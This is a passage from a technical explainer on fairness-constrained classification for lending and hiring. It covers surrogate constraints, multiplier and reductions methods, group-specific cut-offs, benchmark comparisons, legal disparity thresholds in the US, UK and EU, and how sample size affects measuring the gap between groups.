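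SearchFair, Lohaus and colleagues' own method, measures the true risk difference during training. It replaces the constraint with an extra term in the loss, a signed convex surrogate such as the hinge version of RD_κ, weighted by λ. At λ = 0 the classifier typically favours one group, and at λ = 1 the other. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the true risk difference changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero somewhere in between. SearchFair tries the midpoint, computes the true risk difference, keeps the half of the interval in which the sign changes, and repeats this ten times. The surrogate doesn't have to approximate the true risk difference closely, because it only has to move the classifier from one side of zero to the other.

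With flexible classifiers, SearchFair's risk difference was 0.07 on COMPAS, 0.05 on German credit and 0.02 or less on the other four datasets. A non-convex method by Andrew Cotter and colleagues did about as well. On CelebA the error rate rose only from 15% to 17%, but on Adult it rose from 18% to 24%, which is again no better than giving everyone the same prediction. The proof also requires a strongly convex training problem, which excludes most neural networks.

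### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The constraints that Lohaus and colleagues criticised approximated the metric less accurately to keep the problem convex. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem anyway, so recent work has had less reason to accept that inaccuracy. Khatti and colleagues use a surrogate that closely follows the jump from refusal to approval. One option is the sigmoid function σ(at) = 1/(1 + e^(−at)), where t is the distance from the cut-off and a larger a makes the curve steeper. The other is a smoothed step, a ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners. Both stay between 0 and 1, so one extreme score can't outweigh several refusals.

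This lets Khatti and her co-authors bound the true gap. If every surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1 and the surrogate gap is at most ε, the true risk difference is at most (ε + γ)/(1 − γ), or about ε + γ when γ is small. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, this is about 0.06. As with Donini's condition, a developer can confirm the requirement on γ only after training, but a steep curve makes it much easier to meet. With a = 50, everyone more than 0.09 from the cut-off has a value within 0.01 of 0 or 1, whereas with a = 1 the distance would have to be 4.6.

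Khatti and colleagues tested this on Adult and on a dataset of law students, with limits on the impact ratio. With an unscaled sigmoid, the ratio fell far short of the imposed limit. Their networks produce outputs between 0 and 1, so with a cut-off of 0.5, the distance from the cut-off is at most 0.5 and the unscaled sigmoid returns only values from 0.38 to 0.62. With a = 50, the imposed and actual ratios matched closely for both surrogates. When they required a ratio of at least 0.8, the trained classifiers met it on both datasets. They measured these ratios on the training data and report similar results on test data. They also limited the ratio through the covariance, and again found it hard to tell which covariance limit would produce a given ratio.

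They impose the limit as a constraint, whereas many developers add the surrogate to the loss as a penalty. In their comparison, increasing the penalty did not always reduce unfairness on the law data, and finding the right weight required repeated training. With their approach, training may end at a solution that isn't the best one. It is still usually the better choice for a lender that has to meet a stated limit, since the best solution to a convex problem is of little use if it breaks the limit.

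Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, allow no tolerance and require each group's selection rate to equal the whole population's. In the loan table, the protected group's 30% would have to match the overall 42%. They argue that allowing some slack can change the solution unpredictably, while a very small slack can make the problem numerically unstable. Their method attaches a weight to each equality and adjusts the weights during training. They prove that this approximately solves the original problem if the model is rich enough, but the proof assumes that the constraint functions change gradually. A count of yes-or-no decisions changes in jumps, so the theory applies to a smooth surrogate of demographic parity, and the gap between the surrogate and demographic parity itself still has to be checked.

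For models that predict a number, such as an interest rate, researchers can sometimes remove the gap between a proxy and the true disparity. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) limits a proxy for the distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions. It proves that the proxy equals the true disparity when distance is measured by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For the squared Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far predictions would have to move to make the distributions match, the proxy is never smaller than the true disparity, and a developer can calculate a limit on the excess from the data.

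Some methods still use looser proxies. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) covers boosting, which trains a series of simple classifiers on reweighted data. Its proxy for demographic parity requires the two groups to have nearly equal total weight in training. The difference between the totals is linear in the weights, so both limits on it are convex, but the constraint doesn't refer to the classifier's decisions. For example, giving the two groups in the loan table equal total weight would leave their approval rates at 30% and 50%.

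Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, consider a lender that doesn't know its applicants' groups. They estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group from other features, then penalise the correlation between these estimates and the classifier's predicted probabilities. This controls the true risk difference only indirectly, because the penalty uses estimated groups instead of actual ones and predicted probabilities instead of decisions. Predicted probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits the effect of extreme scores. However, a lender without group data can't measure the true risk difference to check whether the penalty worked.

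## Solving the constrained problem and counting the cost

Once a developer has a limit that a learner can use, they can balance it against accuracy by adding the gap between groups to the loss as a penalty, having the training procedure search for the right penalty weight, or training as usual and adjusting the cut-offs afterwards. Under a limit on the risk difference, all three methods ideally produce the same classifier, which has a simple explicit form.

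### Penalties and multipliers

A penalty method minimises L(f) + λ|RD(f)|, where the developer fixes the weight λ in advance. Suppose the lender in the loan example can predict repayment perfectly and knows each applicant's group. Approving only the applicants who would repay gives selection rates of 40% and 60%, a gap of 0.20. Approving one protected applicant who would default adds 0.001 to the error rate and reduces the gap by 1/400 = 0.0025, which lowers the total only if λ is above 0.4. With any smaller weight the learner leaves the gap at 0.20, and with any larger one it closes the gap completely. At exactly 0.4, gaps from 0 to 0.20 all give the same minimum total, so no fixed weight reliably produces a gap of 0.05.

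Real models respond more gradually because some applicants are borderline, but the developer still has to find the weight by trial and error. Barthakur and Chamon point out that trial and error becomes unwieldy with even a moderate number of requirements.

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that the training procedure adjusts itself. After each round, it compares the gap with the limit:

λ ← max(0, λ + step × (RD(f) − τ))

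In the example below, the learner minimises the error rate plus λ × RD, with τ = 0.05 and a step of 1. The weight λ rises while RD is above τ and falls once RD is below it. A second multiplier can enforce the lower limit, RD ≥ −τ, but the example omits it.

| Round | λ | Risk difference | Wrong decisions | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |
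| 4 | 0.45 | −0.40 | 240 | 0 |

In round 4 the weight passes 0.4, so the learner approves every protected applicant. The weight then drops to zero and the cycle repeats. Over the four rounds, the gap averages exactly 0.05, though no single round has that gap, and the number of wrong decisions averages 60. A lender can achieve these averages by picking one of the four classifiers at random for each applicant.

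With smaller steps, λ would climb to about 0.4 and stay close to it. This value is the rate at which the error rate falls as the tolerance is loosened, so loosening the tolerance by 0.01 would prevent 0.4 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 4 wrong decisions.

In convex problems, penalties and constraints are equivalent because each constraint limit corresponds to some fixed penalty weight. Barthakur and Chamon note that this equivalence fails for non-convex problems such as training a neural network.

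### The reductions method

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses multipliers to turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary training problems. The method works with any learner that can give some records more weight than others.

The first step is to write the limit as linear inequalities on group averages. For demographic parity, each group's selection rate may differ from the overall rate by at most ε in either direction, which gives four inequalities for two groups. This ε is different from the tolerance τ, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, warns that the gap between two groups can reach twice ε. In the loan example, the protected group's distance from the overall rate is always 0.6 times the risk difference, because the other group makes up 60% of applicants. Setting ε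 = 0.05 would therefore allow a risk difference of up to 0.083, and a lender that wants a limit of 0.05 has to set ε = 0.03.

Before any adjustment, a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. Each inequality has a multiplier, and in the second step the multipliers change the loss for approving each person. These changes must cancel out across the population. If 60% of applicants are unprotected and 40% are protected, adding 0.10 to the loss for approving an unprotected applicant means subtracting 0.10 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.15 from the loss for approving a protected one.

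| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of refusing | Training weight | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, would repay | −0.15 | 1 | 1.15 | Approve |
| Protected, would default | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | Refuse |
| Unprotected, would repay | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 | Approve |
| Unprotected, would default | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | Refuse |

Each record's label is the decision with the lower cost, and its weight is the difference between the two costs. If the discount for the protected group exceeded 1, approval would have the lower cost even for members who would default, and their labels would change. The learner trains on the weighted records as usual, without any information about the constraint. Kamiran and Calders also reweighted and relabelled data, but they calculated the changes once, from the original labels, whereas the weights here depend on the previous classifiers' decisions.

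In the third step, the algorithm measures the new classifier's selection rates and updates the multipliers using exponentiated gradient, a rule that raises the multipliers for the most violated limits fastest and keeps the total of all multipliers below a cap B. It then trains again. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game between one player who chooses classifiers and another who chooses multipliers. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount ν by changing strategy.

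The final classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. This makes the error rate and the selection rates linear in the mixing proportions, so the problem is convex even though it uses counts of actual decisions, and the constraint needs no surrogate. Apart from sampling error, the mixture exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B, or about 0.01 if B = 100 and ν = 0.01. A higher B tightens this bound but may require more rounds. The proof assumes that the learner solves every weighted problem exactly, but practical learners only approximate the solutions.

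Random decisions are a drawback in lending. In the four-round example above, a protected applicant who would default has a one-in-four chance of a loan. The Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* notes that the method may give different predictions to people with identical features, and that repeated retraining can require a lot of computation.

Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that produces a single fixed classifier. With two groups, the discount for one group determines the surcharge for the other, so a developer can try a range of values, train one classifier for each and choose the best. With four groups, this search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which they consider too computationally demanding.

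"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" tested its randomized classifier on Adult, COMPAS, the Dutch census and a dataset of law students, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees. It matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Kamiran and Calders' reweighing often left a substantial gap between groups. Adjusting a trained model's outputs removed the gap but sometimes caused more errors. On most of the datasets, the methods could greatly reduce the gap with little loss of accuracy, but the Dutch census was an exception, with the largest relative increase in errors.

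### More outcomes and more limits

In *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026) extended the reductions method to decisions with more than two outcomes. Their version of demographic parity requires every group to have the same chance of each outcome, so no outcome has to be labelled favourable. If a lender can grant a full loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and there are two groups, the constraint consists of 12 inequalities. Boubekraoui and colleagues compared their algorithm with six others on seven datasets with more than two outcomes and three with two outcomes. They report that it outperformed the others and improved fairness by up to 92%.

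The algorithm can also enforce several kinds of limit at once, but the limits can still conflict. If the loan classifier had to satisfy equalised odds exactly and keep the risk difference within 0.05, its true positive rate could exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points, which would make it a poor predictor of repayment.

Predictive parity does not fit the reductions method, because it compares repayment rates among the people a classifier approves, and that set changes with the classifier. Jiang and Dobriban avoid this problem by fixing a target repayment rate. If the target is 80% and each group may differ from it by up to five points, the number of approved repayers in each group must be between 0.75 and 0.85 times the group's number of approvals. These limits are linear in the counts. Their method solves the problem for one target, then does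 the same for others.

### The best possible classifier under a limit

Even with unlimited data, a lender could usually know only each applicant's probability of repaying. Without a constraint, the classifier with the fewest expected errors approves everyone whose probability is above 1/2. Statisticians call it Bayes-optimal. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the equivalent under a fairness limit. For the risk difference, it applies a different cut-off to each group:

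- Unprotected group: approve if the probability is above 1/2 + t/(2pᵤ)
- Protected group: approve if the probability is above 1/2 − t/(2pₚ)

Here pᵤ and pₚ are the groups' shares of all applicants, and t is the smallest adjustment that meets the limit. If the unconstrained classifier already meets it, t is zero. (A later formula in the paper omits the 2 in the denominators.)

In the loan example, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, t = 0.12 gives cut-offs of 0.60 for unprotected applicants and 0.35 for protected applicants. At these cut-offs, both ways of narrowing the gap add 1.2 expected errors per percentage point. Approving a protected applicant with a 35% chance of repaying adds 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 expected errors and narrows the gap by 1/400. Refusing an unprotected applicant with a 60% chance adds 0.20 expected errors and narrows it by 1/600. If one way added fewer errors per point, the lender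 could use it more, use the other less, and meet the same limit with fewer errors. The smaller group's cut-off moves further because each decision about one of its members has a larger effect on its selection rate.

The proof adapts the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the 1930s on which statistical test detects the most true effects for a given rate of false alarms. Zeng and colleagues also derive group-specific cut-offs for differences in true positive and false positive rates, using different formulas. If many applicants have exactly the same probability, the best classifier may have to decide at random for those at the cut-off.

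A developer can reach this classifier by changing the data, the training or the output. For example, to obtain a cut-off of 0.35 for the protected group, the developer can multiply the number of repayers in that group's data by 0.65 and the number of defaulters by 0.35. An applicant who had a 35% chance of repaying in the original data then has an even chance in the new data, so an ordinary classifier can use its usual cut-off of 1/2. Weighting the errors in the same proportions during training has the same effect, as does estimating the probabilities and then applying the cut-offs. The three approaches have the same target, but they give different results when data is limited and learners are imperfect.

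### When the protected attribute is unavailable

Some lenders don't know an applicant's group at the time of the decision, or may not use it. The best classifier then needs a cut-off that depends on the other features. If g(x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to the unprotected group, Zeng and colleagues show that the cut-off is

1/2 + (t/2) × [g(x)/pᵤ − (1 − g(x))/pₚ]

Suppose that income is the only feature that carries information about group membership. In the income bands used earlier, 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners are unprotected. The bracketed term is 0.83 for high earners and −0.83 for low earners, so t = 0.12 gives a cut-off of 0.55 for high earners and 0.45 for low earners.

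This rule treats people identically if they differ only in group, but it uses income as a stand-in for group, like redlining in reverse. The 100 high earners in the protected group face a stricter cut-off than they would without the constraint, while the 200 low earners in the other group face an easier one. The rule is also less efficient, because approving one more low earner narrows the gap by an average of 0.6/400 − 0.4/600 = 0.00083, a third of the effect of approving someone the lender knows to be in the protected group.

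The lender still needs group data for training, but with it the reductions method can produce a similar rule without calculating g(x). Most low earners are in the protected group, so the average training penalty for approving a low earner falls, and a learner that doesn't take group membership as an input responds to that average.

Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, adjust an existing model's predictions without retraining it, whether or not the protected attribute is available at decision time. Their method estimates the probability of each outcome and, if necessary, of each group, then uses multipliers to adjust the loss for each outcome and chooses the outcome with the lowest. It can also limit how often the model declines to decide, or how many decisions change from those of an earlier model. A bank might prefer to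 retrain, because this adjustment would require it to estimate each applicant's probable race when deciding on the loan.

### The least possible number of errors

The loan example gives a lower limit on the errors that a constraint requires. A lender that predicts repayment perfectly has a gap of 0.20 and has to remove 0.15 of it to reach τ = 0.05. It can approve protected applicants who would default, which takes 0.15 × 400 = 60 wrong decisions, or refuse unprotected applicants who would repay, which takes 0.15 × 600 = 90. A mixture takes between 60 and 90. The minimum is therefore 60 wrong decisions in 1,000, and accuracy falls from 100% to 94%. For any two groups, the formula is

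least error rate = share of the smaller group × (gap in base rates − τ) = 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.06

With τ = 0.10 the minimum is 40 errors.

This calculation weights both kinds of error equally. If approving someone who defaults costs the lender four times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid, the 60 wrong approvals cost as much as 240 wrong refusals. The cheapest way to meet the limit is then to refuse 90 applicants who would have repaid, which doesn't help anyone in the protected group get a loan. A limit on the risk difference permits this. The developer could prevent it by fixing each group's selection rate, a type of constraint that Barthakur and Chamon call prescriptive. Requiring rates of 55% and 60%, for example, would force the lender to approve more of the protected group.

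When prediction is imperfect, removing the first few points of the gap often adds few errors. Suppose 60 protected applicants just below the cut-off each have a 45% chance of repaying. Refusing them all produces 27 errors on average, and approving them all produces 33, only six more. As the tolerance shrinks, the lender has to change decisions in clearer cases. Zeng and colleagues prove that for the best possible classifiers, each further reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last.

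### Why the cost may be smaller, or only apparent

The minimum of 60 applies to total errors, not additional ones. The lender in the original example already makes 264 errors, so it could reach τ = 0.05 without increasing that total if it corrected some of them. The earlier set of decisions with every gap within 0.10 halved the risk difference and still had 264 errors. A poor model leaves room for such improvements, and a constraint may prompt the developer to find them.

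Biased labels can make a constraint appear to reduce accuracy when it actually increases it. Suppose again that loan officers marked 80 of the 240 protected applicants who would repay as bad risks. A classifier that reproduces these labels perfectly has a recorded accuracy of 100%, but its true accuracy is 92% because 80 of its decisions are wrong. If the constraint makes it approve 60 of those 80 people, recorded accuracy falls to 94% and true accuracy rises to 98%.

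This works only if the classifier can identify the applicants who would repay. If it chose 60 at random from the 240 protected applicants with unfavourable labels, about 20 would repay and 40 would default. Recorded accuracy would be 94% in both cases, but true accuracy would fall to 90% with random selection.

*FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that act during training, acknowledges that accuracy is a problematic measure when the labels are biased. It also reports average precision and AUC, but these compare predictions with the same recorded labels, so they can be misleading too. It lists measuring unbiased accuracy as future work.

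Constrained models sometimes have higher accuracy on test data than unconstrained ones. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, observed this and offer the simple explanation that fairness methods often use far more computing time. They also cite research suggesting that constraints can help when labels contain errors, by improving learning on small subpopulations, or when the data change after training.

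### Comparisons on real data

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared ways of enforcing a constraint on US Census data from Folktables. In the first experiment, a small neural network predicted whether each of 17,917 people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, with white and non-white people as the two groups. They tested ordinary training, a penalty and four constrained methods:

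- The augmented Lagrangian method combines a multiplier with a penalty on the squared violation.
- Its smoothed version also discourages large jumps between steps.
- The switching subgradient method reduces the loss while the limit holds and reduces the violation when it does not.
- Stochastic Ghost chooses each step by solving a small problem that includes the limits.

With two groups, their measure of independence is half the risk difference, so the table shows twice that measure. The results are averages over ten runs on test data.

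| Method | Risk difference | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.196 | 20.9% |
| Penalty | 0.182 | 21.1% |
| Switching subgradient | 0.206 | 21.2% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.166 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.172 | 23.9% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.116 | 24.4% |

The augmented Lagrangian reduced the risk difference the most, by eight percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and worsened the sufficiency score from 0.061 to 0.221. The smoothed version improved every fairness measure with a smaller loss of accuracy. The penalty method reduced the risk difference by less than its standard deviation across runs, which was about 0.03.

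A constraint on selection rates could do more than these figures show, because Kliachkin and colleagues instead limited the difference between the groups' average losses. A lender required to limit the risk difference can't rely on limiting the difference in losses to do it.

Their second experiment used data from Virginia, with five categories of marital status. The constrained methods kept within their limits. The penalty method met every limit on the training data but eventually exceeded the limit for divorced people on the test data. Overall performance was otherwise similar, but the penalty method took extra runs to tune and was more sensitive to its weight. This supports using multipliers more for convenience than for accuracy. Kliachkin and colleagues add that no existing algorithm has a guarantee that covers neural networks with constraints of this kind.

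Cruz and Hardt tested whether developers need to constrain training at all. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, including five Folktables tasks with up to 2.3 million records. On each dataset they used four ordinary learners and five fairness methods in 20 combinations, with 50 random settings for each. They took the most accurate underlying model and gave each racial group its own cut-offs, chosen to maximise accuracy at various limits on the violation of equalised odds. At every limit, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

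Earlier studies often found the opposite, but Cruz and Hardt identify two flaws in the comparisons. Researchers usually adjusted cut-offs to make error rates exactly equal across groups, but allowed the competing methods some difference. They also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could seem better at enforcing fairness only because its model was better. To correct for these flaws, Cruz and Hardt "unprocess" each constrained model by choosing the group cut-offs that maximise its accuracy without any constraint. This measures how good its scores are, and they can then adjust the best model's cut-offs to whatever limit they want to compare. The first flaw may explain why Agarwal and colleagues found that adjusting outputs sometimes caused more errors than their own method.

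The reductions method was one of the best training-time methods, but it took about ten times as long to fit as the boosted trees it used. Adjusting the cut-offs took little extra time.

Cruz and Hardt tested equalised odds, not the risk difference, and used only tabular data. Zeng and colleagues' work gives good reason to expect the same pattern for the risk difference, since group-specific cut-offs are optimal there too. On three of the five Folktables tasks, the most accurate underlying model came from a fairness method, so such methods may help produce good scores even if a developer then discards their cut-offs.

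The choice of dataset can also decide the outcome of a comparison. Kliachkin and colleagues quote a finding from *FFB* that some widely used datasets do not consistently show fairness problems. A method may appear to succeed on such data because there was little unfairness to correct.

### When to constrain training

For tabular data, adjusting the cut-offs of an accurate model is the better starting point if the lender knows each applicant's group and may lawfully use that information. This takes little compute and lets the lender set the gap between groups directly and change the tolerance without retraining.

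Constraining during training is more useful when the finished model must work without group membership and the lender does not want to estimate it for each applicant. It can also help when the available model is far from the best possible. Cut-offs cannot change how a model ranks people within a group, so if it ranks protected applicants inaccurately, a lower cut-off will approve many of the wrong people. Training with different weights may produce a better ranking. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proved that adjusting a nearly optimal predictor gives a nearly optimal result under equalised odds, but their guarantee does not extend to weak predictors.

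A developer who is unsure can train both kinds of model and compare their errors at the same risk difference. Comparing a constrained model at 0.05 with an adjusted one at zero would repeat the mistake Cruz and Hardt found in earlier studies.

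## Setting the tolerance and testing whether it is met

Researchers usually let the user choose the tolerance τ, and developers often take a value from discrimination law. But courts and regulators use the best-known legal thresholds to decide whether a disparity needs an explanation, and a gap on either side of the threshold may be lawful or unlawful.

### The four-fifths rule

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published the most widely used threshold in 1978. As Romei and Ruggieri describe it, a selection rate for the protected group below four-fifths of the other group's rate is prima facie evidence of indirect discrimination, which stands unless the employer rebuts it. The impact ratio in the loan table is 0.6, so the lender fails this test. To reach 0.8 while still approving half of the other group, the lender would have to approve 160 protected applicants instead of 120.

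Because the rule limits a ratio, the gap it allows depends on how many people the lender approves:

largest risk difference = 0.2 × selection rate of the unprotected group

The four-fifths rule allows a risk difference of up to one fifth of the unprotected group's selection rate. This limit is 0.10 when a lender approves half of the unprotected group, but only 0.02 when it approves a tenth. A fixed limit of 0.05 is therefore stricter than the four-fifths rule if the unprotected group's selection rate is above 25%, and looser if it is below.

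The test result also depends on sample size. Romei and Ruggieri describe the test as checking whether the ratio is below 0.8 at some confidence level, typically 95%. For the loan table, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.51 to 0.71, so the lender clearly fails. With the same selection rates but only 50 applicants, the interval would be 0.28 to 1.28, which is compatible with equal treatment.

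*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) warns developers against treating the ratio as a legal finding. A US disparate impact case also involves choosing a relevant comparison population, showing a statistically significant difference and considering the employer's defences. An employer may have a good defence at a ratio of 0.7, or may still have to explain the difference at 0.85.

### Three standard deviations

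The other well-known US threshold comes from *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about grand juries in Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of a county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years. Random selection would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. The Court remarked that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make random selection doubtful. Romei and Ruggieri give the rule as three.

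For the loan table, the calculation is as follows:

- The lender made 420 loans, and 40% of applicants were in the protected group, so the expected number of loans to that group is 168.
- The standard deviation is √(420 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 10.0.
- The group received 120 loans, which is 48 too few, or 4.8 standard deviations.

The lender also fails this test. The formula treats each loan as an independent draw from a very large population, which suits a jury list better than a lender that approves 42% of its applicants. Accounting for the limited pool of applicants reduces the standard deviation to 7.7 and raises the shortfall to 6.3 standard deviations.

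Like other significance tests, this rule makes a poor tolerance, because the gap it allows depends on the number of applicants. With 100 applicants and the same selection rates, the shortfall would be 1.5 standard deviations and the lender would pass. With a million applicants, the lender would fail over a gap of 0.4 percentage points.

### The 5% limit attributed to British law

Zhang and colleagues justify a tolerance of 0.05 by stating that British sex discrimination legislation from 1975 sets this value. Žliobaitė cites the same legislation for a ratio with an 80% cut-off.

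The *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* does not support the figure of 5%. Its definition of indirect discrimination covers a requirement that applies equally to men and women but that a "considerably smaller" proportion of women than men can comply with. The requirement must also be to the woman's detriment, and the employer must be unable to justify it. The definition gives no percentage, and "considerably smaller" could describe either a difference or a ratio.

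British courts found indirect discrimination with a gap of less than 5 percentage points. In *London Underground Ltd v Edwards*, all male train operators but only 95.2% of female operators could work a new roster. According to The Independent's *New roster created discrimination on sex ground* (1998), the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of unlawful discrimination. The gap was 4.8 points and the impact ratio 0.95, so the roster would have met both a 5-point limit and the four-fifths rule.

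XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* also reports that there were 2,023 men and only 21 women, and the whole gap came from one woman. If that one operator had been equally likely to be any of the 2,044, the chance of it being a woman would have been about 1%. The tribunal could also consider the common knowledge that more working women than men have childcare responsibilities.

A larger gap caused more difficulty in the *Seymour-Smith* litigation. The UK barred most employees with less than two years' service from claiming unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. In *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, Ex Parte Seymour-Smith and Another* (1995), the government's lawyer compared the proportions who could comply, which gives a ratio of women to men of 0.89. The applicants' lawyer wanted the ratio of the proportions who could not, which shows women failing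 the condition 1.4 times as often as men.

According to a judgment published by BAILII, an online law library, the Divisional Court decided that the applicants had not shown that a considerably smaller proportion of women than men could comply with the rule, but the Court of Appeal allowed their appeal under EU law. The European Court of Justice said in 1999 that the 1985 figures did not appear to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller disparity could count if it persisted for years. The House of Lords then held by a majority that this disparity did count, but that the government had justified the rule. No fixed tolerance would reproduce both this result and the one in *Edwards*.

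### How European courts judge a disparity

EU law has no fixed threshold either. Wachter and colleagues collected the expressions the European Court of Justice has used, such as "far more" women than men and a "considerably lower percentage". The Court has occasionally relied on figures, finding a disparity sufficient when women made up 80%, 87% or 89% of the people affected. One of its advisers suggested that 60% would probably not be enough.

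These percentages are a protected group's share of the people disadvantaged, not selection rates, so they depend on the protected group's size. If men and women apply in equal numbers and women receive 80% of the refusals, the lender refuses women four times as often. But if a minority makes up 5% of applicants and the lender refuses them ten times as often as everyone else, they still account for only 34% of refusals. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted weaker figures for minorities, as in a Czech case where Roma children made up 50–90% of the pupils in some special schools but about 2% of the population.

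Judges also consider how long the disparity has lasted. Claimants may rely on common sense or the surrounding circumstances instead of statistics.

### The law in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, the rules on equal access to credit. In December the Department of Justice repealed the disparate-impact provisions in its regulations for organisations that receive federal money.

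However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015. Private claimants can sue under these laws even if federal agencies do not enforce them, and some states have their own disparate-impact laws. A US employer therefore still has reason to monitor its impact ratio. Whether a lender does too depends largely on the current text of Regulation B.

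The EU has moved towards more testing, but more slowly than it first planned. According to Grazioso and colleagues, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which prescribe no fairness metric, will apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Equality law already applies, and under the EU's race directive a statistical disparity may be enough to shift the burden of proof to the lender. The equality directives cover practices that "would" put a group at a disadvantage, so a claimant does not have to wait for harm.

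In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 replaced the 1975 Act. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, explain that a claimant must show a "particular disadvantage" to a group, but need not show why it arises or that it affects every member. The test again has no percentage threshold.

A developer has to justify the tolerance τ by its consequences. With 400 protected applicants, every 0.01 of risk difference represents four approvals, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows a shortfall of up to 20 approvals. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a refusal harms an applicant and whether the lender can justify the gap.

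### Whether a model may use the protected attribute

Žliobaitė's rule, which allows the protected attribute in training but not in decisions, is a sensible default, although the law differs between countries.

UK law prohibits treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, but it has no general ban on considering one, according to Sargeant and Magnusson. Deleting the characteristic from the data does not remove the risk of liability, because courts treat an exact proxy, such as pregnancy for sex, as the characteristic itself. Good intentions are no defence to direct discrimination. One exception allows financial services to use age when they price risk. Sargeant and Magnusson found no official guidance on using protected attributes in automated decisions.

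Setting separate cut-offs for each group is legally much riskier than using the protected attribute only in training, and a UK court would probably regard it as direct discrimination. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on hiring tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is less clear whether a constraint that uses the attribute only in training counts as disparate treatment.

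Data protection and credit rules may also limit what a developer can collect. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin and health but, as Grazioso and colleagues point out, not to data on sex or age. UK law may allow an organisation to process specially protected data if it needs them to review equality of treatment. US credit rules generally stop lenders from asking about race or sex except for home loans, so many lenders cannot measure the gap directly.

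### How precisely a sample measures the gap

Once a developer has chosen τ, someone has to check whether the classifier meets it. The observed gap is only an estimate of the gap among all future applicants. Romei and Ruggieri give the standard 95% interval as the observed gap plus or minus

d = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' refusal rates and n₁ and n₂ their sizes. For the loan table, d = 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.50 × 0.50/600) = 0.06, so the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.26. The lender's gap is almost certainly above 0.05.

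Showing that a gap is small takes more data. Suppose a new classifier approves exactly 42% of each group in a test on 1,000 people. The observed gap is zero, but the interval is −0.062 to 0.062. The true gap could exceed the limit of 0.05 in either direction, so the test does not establish that the classifier meets it.

The table shows roughly how many people the developer would need for the whole interval to fit between −0.05 and 0.05, if 40% of them are in the protected group and the classifier approves about 42% overall.

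| Observed gap | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,560 |
| 0.02 | 4,300 |
| 0.03 | 9,700 |
| 0.04 | 39,000 |

Statisticians who test whether two rates are nearly equal often use a 90% interval, since this limits the chance of wrongly passing a classifier to 5%. Using a 90% interval reduces the first figure to about 1,100, which is still more than the lender has.

When the observed gap is in the middle of the range, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If the observed gap among the 1,000 people is 0.05, the interval is about −0.01 to 0.11. An applicant could not show that there is any gap, and the lender could not show that the gap is within its limit. A developer who reports "no significant difference" has therefore not shown that the constraint holds.

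The formula is unreliable when very few people are in a group or have a given outcome, as with the 21 women in *Edwards*. Romei and Ruggieri mention a simple correction that adds about one person to each cell of the table, and exact methods for the smallest samples.

### Why a constraint can fail on new applicants

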